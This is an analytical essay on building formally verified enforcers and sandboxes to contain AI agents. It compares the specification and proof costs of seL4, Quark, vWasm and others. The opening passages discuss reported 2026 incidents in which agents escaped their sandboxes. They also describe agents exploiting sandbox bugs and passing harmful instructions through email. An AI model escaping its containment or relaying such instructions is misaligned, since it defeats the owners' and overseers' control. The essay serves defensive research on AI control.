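AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes two reactions to such incidents. AI safety researchers have largely seen them as a crisis for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems themselves less likely to take harmful actions. They expect more damaging incidents as agents become more capable and learn to reason covertly. Cybersecurity practitioners have mostly blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Willison quotes one of them, Thomas Ptacek, who believes that a freely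 available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way with suitable tools. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

Both sides have reason to want better enforcers. Olson, in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face*, notes that a sandbox is also software and can contain bugs, which AI models are getting better at finding. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses the view that an ordinary virtual machine has too much attack surface to contain an agent skilled at hacking. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), has long called for stronger sandbox mechanisms, and his research group has published work on new hardware and software for them. *Airlock* (2026) argues for a small, hardware-backed enforcer outside the agent's operating system, so that the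 rules and logs should survive even if the agent takes over that system.

A proof is especially useful against an attacker that is good at finding bugs. A theorem about every U already covers a better agent that might appear next year, while testing a sandbox against today's agents reveals little about what that agent might find.

Verifying the kernel alone would not have prevented the incidents of 2026. The proxy was a trusted component and needed its own proof. The open internet connection was a configuration mistake, and a verified kernel would still have provided it as configured.

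Even without such mistakes, an agent can misuse the access it needs for its work. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) notes that isolation mechanisms can support a claim about isolation, but other safety claims need further evidence. In the passage Willison quotes, Green warns that email, chat or shared documents could replace the agents' shared package store. An agent that may read and send email can receive harmful instructions in one message and pass them on in another. An enforcer that permits email will allow both messages, and a more capable agent may write more persuasive ones.

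Owners could limit the harm agents could do by giving them very little access, but agents need access to be useful. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that known methods of control from outside the AI system would have prevented the best-known incident, but that controlling increasingly capable agents remains an unsolved problem. It also predicts that investing further in control will achieve more than investing further in alignment. The evidence supports the first claim for the incidents described here, because familiar security failures caused them. The comparison between control and alignment is harder to judge because it depends on how much access future agents receive.

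When an agent only reads one file and returns a number, a verified sandbox could prevent most of the harm its owner might worry about, provided that somebody checks the number. But an agent that can send email, make payments and change a company's software has access to much of what its owner wants to protect. Its safety also depends on how it uses that access, and on whether people or other programs notice misuse in time to stop it.

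## How much specification is saved and where it reappears

An enforcement kernel leaves its users exposed to many kinds of harm, so it is worth building only if it saves a lot of work. The table gives the number of lines people had to specify and prove for four of the systems described earlier. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| System | Specification | Code it covers | Proof | Effort | Unspecified code |
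|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4,900 | 8,500 | 165,000 | 11 person-years | Any program, including all of Linux |
| Quark | 142 | 859 | 4,383 | 6 person-months | 969,109 lines of WebKit |
| vWasm | 2,068 | 3,607, including its proof | – | 2 person-years | Any WebAssembly program |
| EverParse, for Hyper-V's virtual switch | 5,026 | 22,393 | – | – | The rest of the switch |

The seL4 figures come from *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog, microkerneldude. Heiser points out that the totals often quoted for the proof, 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, include automatically generated proofs and reusable libraries. The figures for Quark come from Jang and colleagues, those for vWasm from Bosamiya and colleagues, and those for EverParse from Swamy and colleagues.

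The rows count somewhat different things. For Quark, the specification is its list of security properties. For vWasm, it is mostly a model of the processor, because the theorem is short. For EverParse, it is the description of the message formats, from which the tool generates the code and its proof. The effort figures for Quark and vWasm include writing the code, while the figure for seL4 covers only the proof.

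Cedar doesn't fit in the table because its proofs cover a Lean model, while its customers run a separate Rust engine. The specification that matters most to a Cedar user is the policy, which can be as short as AWS's two rules about refunds.

A kernel's specification can be long compared with the kernel's own code. seL4 has 58 lines of specification for every 100 lines of C, and one small system in Heiser's comparison has 600 lines of specification for 500 lines of code. At these ratios, specifying an ordinary program would be almost like writing it twice. But a kernel can confine much more code than it contains. Heiser says mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. If seL4 confines a system of 10 million lines, its specification is only 0.05% as long as the code it confines. WebKit, which Quark confines, is nearly 7,000 times as long as Quark's list of security properties.

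The specification is smaller because it leaves some properties unproved, and some of those turn out not to hold. vWasm's theorem doesn't cover whether the compiler translates programs correctly. When its developers generated test programs that checked their own results, they found more than 15 translation errors. None of the errors let a program escape its sandbox, but ruling them out would have taken a larger specification.

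### Why proofs grow faster than specifications

Researchers often compare verification projects by the number of lines of proof for each line of code. Heiser calls this ratio meaningless, because the length of a proof depends on how much the specification demands. His example is a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, for which someone might write three specifications:

- The output is as long as the input and in increasing order. A function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies this.
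- In addition, every number in the output occurs in the input. The function may still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1.
- In addition, every number occurs as often in the output as in the input. Now the function has to sort.

Each specification takes more work to prove than the one before, although the sorting code stays the same.

*Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, the relation held for 15,018 lemmas (smaller results used in larger proofs). The lemmas came from seL4 and a public archive of Isabelle proofs.

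Heiser finds the result intuitive. Proving that an operation keeps some condition true requires considering all the data that can affect the operation and all the other code that can change that data. Doubling both quadruples the number of combinations to consider.

The evidence is weaker for whole systems than for lemmas. If the relation held exactly, dividing the lines of proof by the square of the lines of specification would give the same number for every system. With both counted in thousands, Heiser's figures give

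165 / 4.9² ≈ 6.9 for seL4 and 24 / 1.7² ≈ 8.3 for SeKVM, a verified hypervisor.

These are fairly close, but CertiKOS, with 95,000 lines of proof and 1,400 of specification, comes out at about 48. Heiser warns against reading much into so few systems. He also notes that the 2015 study covered only proofs that people guide by hand, so automatic solvers might behave differently.

Even so, the relation explains why leaving code unspecified can save so much effort. Suppose a whole system needs 100 units of specification, and one module that needs 5 units can enforce the property. In the table, effort is assumed to be the square of the specification's size.

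| What people specify and prove | Effort | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system in one piece | 100² = 10,000 | None |
| 20 independent modules of 5 units each | 20 × 5² = 500 | 20-fold |
| The enforcing module alone | 5² = 25 | 400-fold |
| The enforcing module and three trusted components, each proved separately | 4 × 5² = 100 | 100-fold |
| The same four parts, proved together | 20² = 400 | 25-fold |

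The second row follows Heiser's n²/k estimate. The calculation leaves out the work of proving that the modules together do what the whole system should. It also shows how quickly trusted components use up the saving, especially if they are so interdependent that they need a single proof.

seL4 itself can't be divided this way, because almost everything in the kernel is connected to everything else. Heiser jokingly defines a microkernel as "the black gunk that's left when you pull all the easy bits out". Much of the proof effort went into conditions that involve the whole kernel, which is a strong reason to keep anything unnecessary out of it.

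Dividing code into components works better above the kernel, because seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. In LionsOS, the open-source system built on seL4, most components have fewer than 500 lines. A second-year student wrote its driver for one network controller in 569 lines, while the Linux driver has 4,775. Heiser reports early experiments showing that automatic tools can verify components this small and simple one at a time.

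### Where specification comes back

Some of the specification that the kernel avoids has to go somewhere else, and seL4's developers deliberately moved part of it into the configuration. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) explain that they wanted one kernel to serve many kinds of system without a new proof for each. The kernel therefore provides general mechanisms, and the designer of each system decides which components may do what. The designer also has to check that these decisions satisfy the conditions of the security theorems, which a theorem prover can help with.

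Quark's developers put the rules about tabs and cookies in the kernel, so a user has almost nothing to configure. Cedar is closer to seL4, since every owner has to write a correct policy.

Trusted components still need specifications of their ordinary behaviour. On the HACMS quadcopter, isolation removed the need to specify the camera software, but someone had to define what counts as a correctly authenticated command. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* suggests building a library of verified components that many systems need, such as input filters, key storage, file systems and network software. Designers could then reuse the components' specifications too, but they would still have to prove that the components work together.

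The rest of the specification reappears as assumptions about the environment. Quark's kernel relies on 538 lines of OCaml and C to make its system calls. Another 143 lines specify what this code should do, but nobody proved that it does. That specification is about as long as the one for what the kernel guarantees. In vWasm, the trusted processor model is more than half as long as the sandboxing pass and its proof. Safety monitors also need a model of the physical world.

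Testing uses the real program but still depends on assumptions like these. Klein and colleagues point out that testers rarely use the exact machine on which the software will later run, and that they assume their test inputs are representative. Even testing every path through an operating system can miss an error that appears only when the kernel writes a wrong value into a page table.

### Bugs at the edges of a proof

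*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that each run across several computers. Most of the bugs were where verified code met unverified code. The proofs had relied on assumptions that turned out to be false.

seL4's history fits this pattern, since the defects found in its verified configurations were also in code or behaviour that the proofs took for granted. Its developers have removed some of these assumptions. NICTA's *3 Years After L4 Verified* (2012), from the research organisation where the kernel's developers then worked, still lists the compiler, the linker, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code as assumed correct. Translation validation now covers the compiler and linker on some processors, and the assembly code on Arm is little more than half as long, but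 the boot code hasn't shrunk.

The gap is wider when people prove a design and then write the program separately. Hazmat is an open-source tool that runs AI coding agents under a separate user account, so they can work on one project without reading the owner's passwords and keys. About 5.5% of its code is a specification in TLA+, a language for describing designs so that a program can check them. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* points out that the check covers this description of the containment, not the Go program that users install, which may have its own bugs.

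Hazmat includes a demonstration that users can run. A confined command writes a file into a test project and then tries to read a private key from the user's home directory. The write succeeds and the read fails. This is useful evidence about the installed program, but it tests only one way of reaching one file. The checked design covers many more possibilities, but an error in the Go code could stop the program from following that design.

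A proof can also miss an error because the specification doesn't mention it. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes a way to look for such omissions. If a piece of code could be replaced with anything and the proof would still succeed, the specification doesn't cover that piece. In a system with an enforcement kernel, the unspecified part should be replaceable in this way. If a function inside the kernel is also replaceable, the proof provides no assurance about that function, and someone should check whether the specification has a gap.

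### Which systems suit the approach

*Securing Systems via Design and Proof*, a set of lecture slides about Quark, gives two conditions for the approach. The system must be divisible into confined components and a small enforcer, and the policy must be about access to resources. Browsers, web servers and remote-login servers meet both. The camera software that has to identify the right building meets only the first.

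*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that the returns diminish in two situations. The first is a system whose structure changes while it runs, because an analysis of a fixed diagram no longer describes it. Quark's users open and close tabs, so its kernel and proof must handle any number of them. This was manageable because every new tab follows the same rules. It would be harder if components could create new kinds of components or connections.

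The other situation arises when a property depends on trusted components that are too large or too numerous. Suppose an office wants to guarantee that its assistant software never sends a customer's data to the wrong person. The assistant has to both read the data and send messages, so an access rule can't provide the guarantee by denying it one of these abilities. If the office adds a filter that decides who the right person is, the filter's specification has to cover customers, employees and contracts, and could become almost as long as the one the office was trying to avoid.

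The costs also depend on whether a system can reuse an existing kernel. Klein and colleagues estimate that verifying seL4 cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering, though less than full certification of high-assurance software. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, which has some of the same authors, claims that people can now build highly assured systems on seL4 for less than the cost of traditional testing. The two claims are compatible because a new project doesn't pay for the kernel's proof again. But the HACMS team had to develop many of its tools first, so a project pays the lower price only if existing tools and proofs meet its needs.

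### Changing the code after the proof

Replacing the confined code takes very little work because the proof doesn't depend on it. Quark's developers changed only 250 lines of WebKit to connect it to their kernel, and at worst they would have to redo those changes for a new version.

Changing the enforcer takes much more work. According to *Securing Systems via Design and Proof*, adding cookies to Quark took more than a month, even though all the necessary pieces already existed. One change to the way seL4 handles calls between programs took 17% of the proof effort. Reflex reduced this work for kernels like Quark's by automating the proofs. Reflex took about 7,500 lines of Coq, compared with about 5,500 for Quark alone, but it works for several different programs.

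### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs has been most of the work in verification, so AI systems that write them could considerably change the effort required. Even an untrustworthy language model can write proofs, because the proof checker rejects wrong ones. Such a model can also write the enforcer's code, as long as it supplies a proof, accepted by the checker, that the code meets a specification people have reviewed.

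Tether's developers already divide the work this way for their monitor for AI agents, but their task is far smaller than verifying a kernel. Tether's seven invariants concern a policy with 24 rules, whereas seL4's first proof needed 165,000 lines. Success with Tether therefore doesn't show that a model could verify a kernel.

In 2025, Heiser wrote on his blog, microkerneldude, that there was almost no chance automatic tools would soon verify something as complex as seL4. He was writing about solvers, which work well on simple specifications but struggle with complicated ones. Language models can write the same step-by-step proofs that people write in Isabelle, so his argument doesn't settle what they can do. Klein and colleagues observed in 2017 that even fully automatic provers needed people to supply invariants, and Tether's users still have to state the invariants they want.

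Easier proofs would also reduce the effort an enforcement kernel saves. In the example with 100 units of specification, proving only 5 of them cuts the proof effort 400-fold. If proofs took no effort, the remaining work would be writing and reviewing the specification. Assuming this work grows in proportion to length, 5 units would still take a twentieth of the effort of 100. For software such as the camera's, effortless proofs wouldn't help with the other 95 units, because nobody knows how to write them.

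A language model can draft both a specification and its proof, but no checker can confirm that the specification describes what people want. Coq accepted both versions of Quark's non-interference theorem, first between tabs and later between domains, and people had to decide which property made the better browser.

Hazmat's users have to make such a decision before each session. Hazmat lists the directory the agent can change, the paths it can only read, and whether it can use the network. The user has to judge whether the task needs all of this access, and whether the agent could do unacceptable harm with it.
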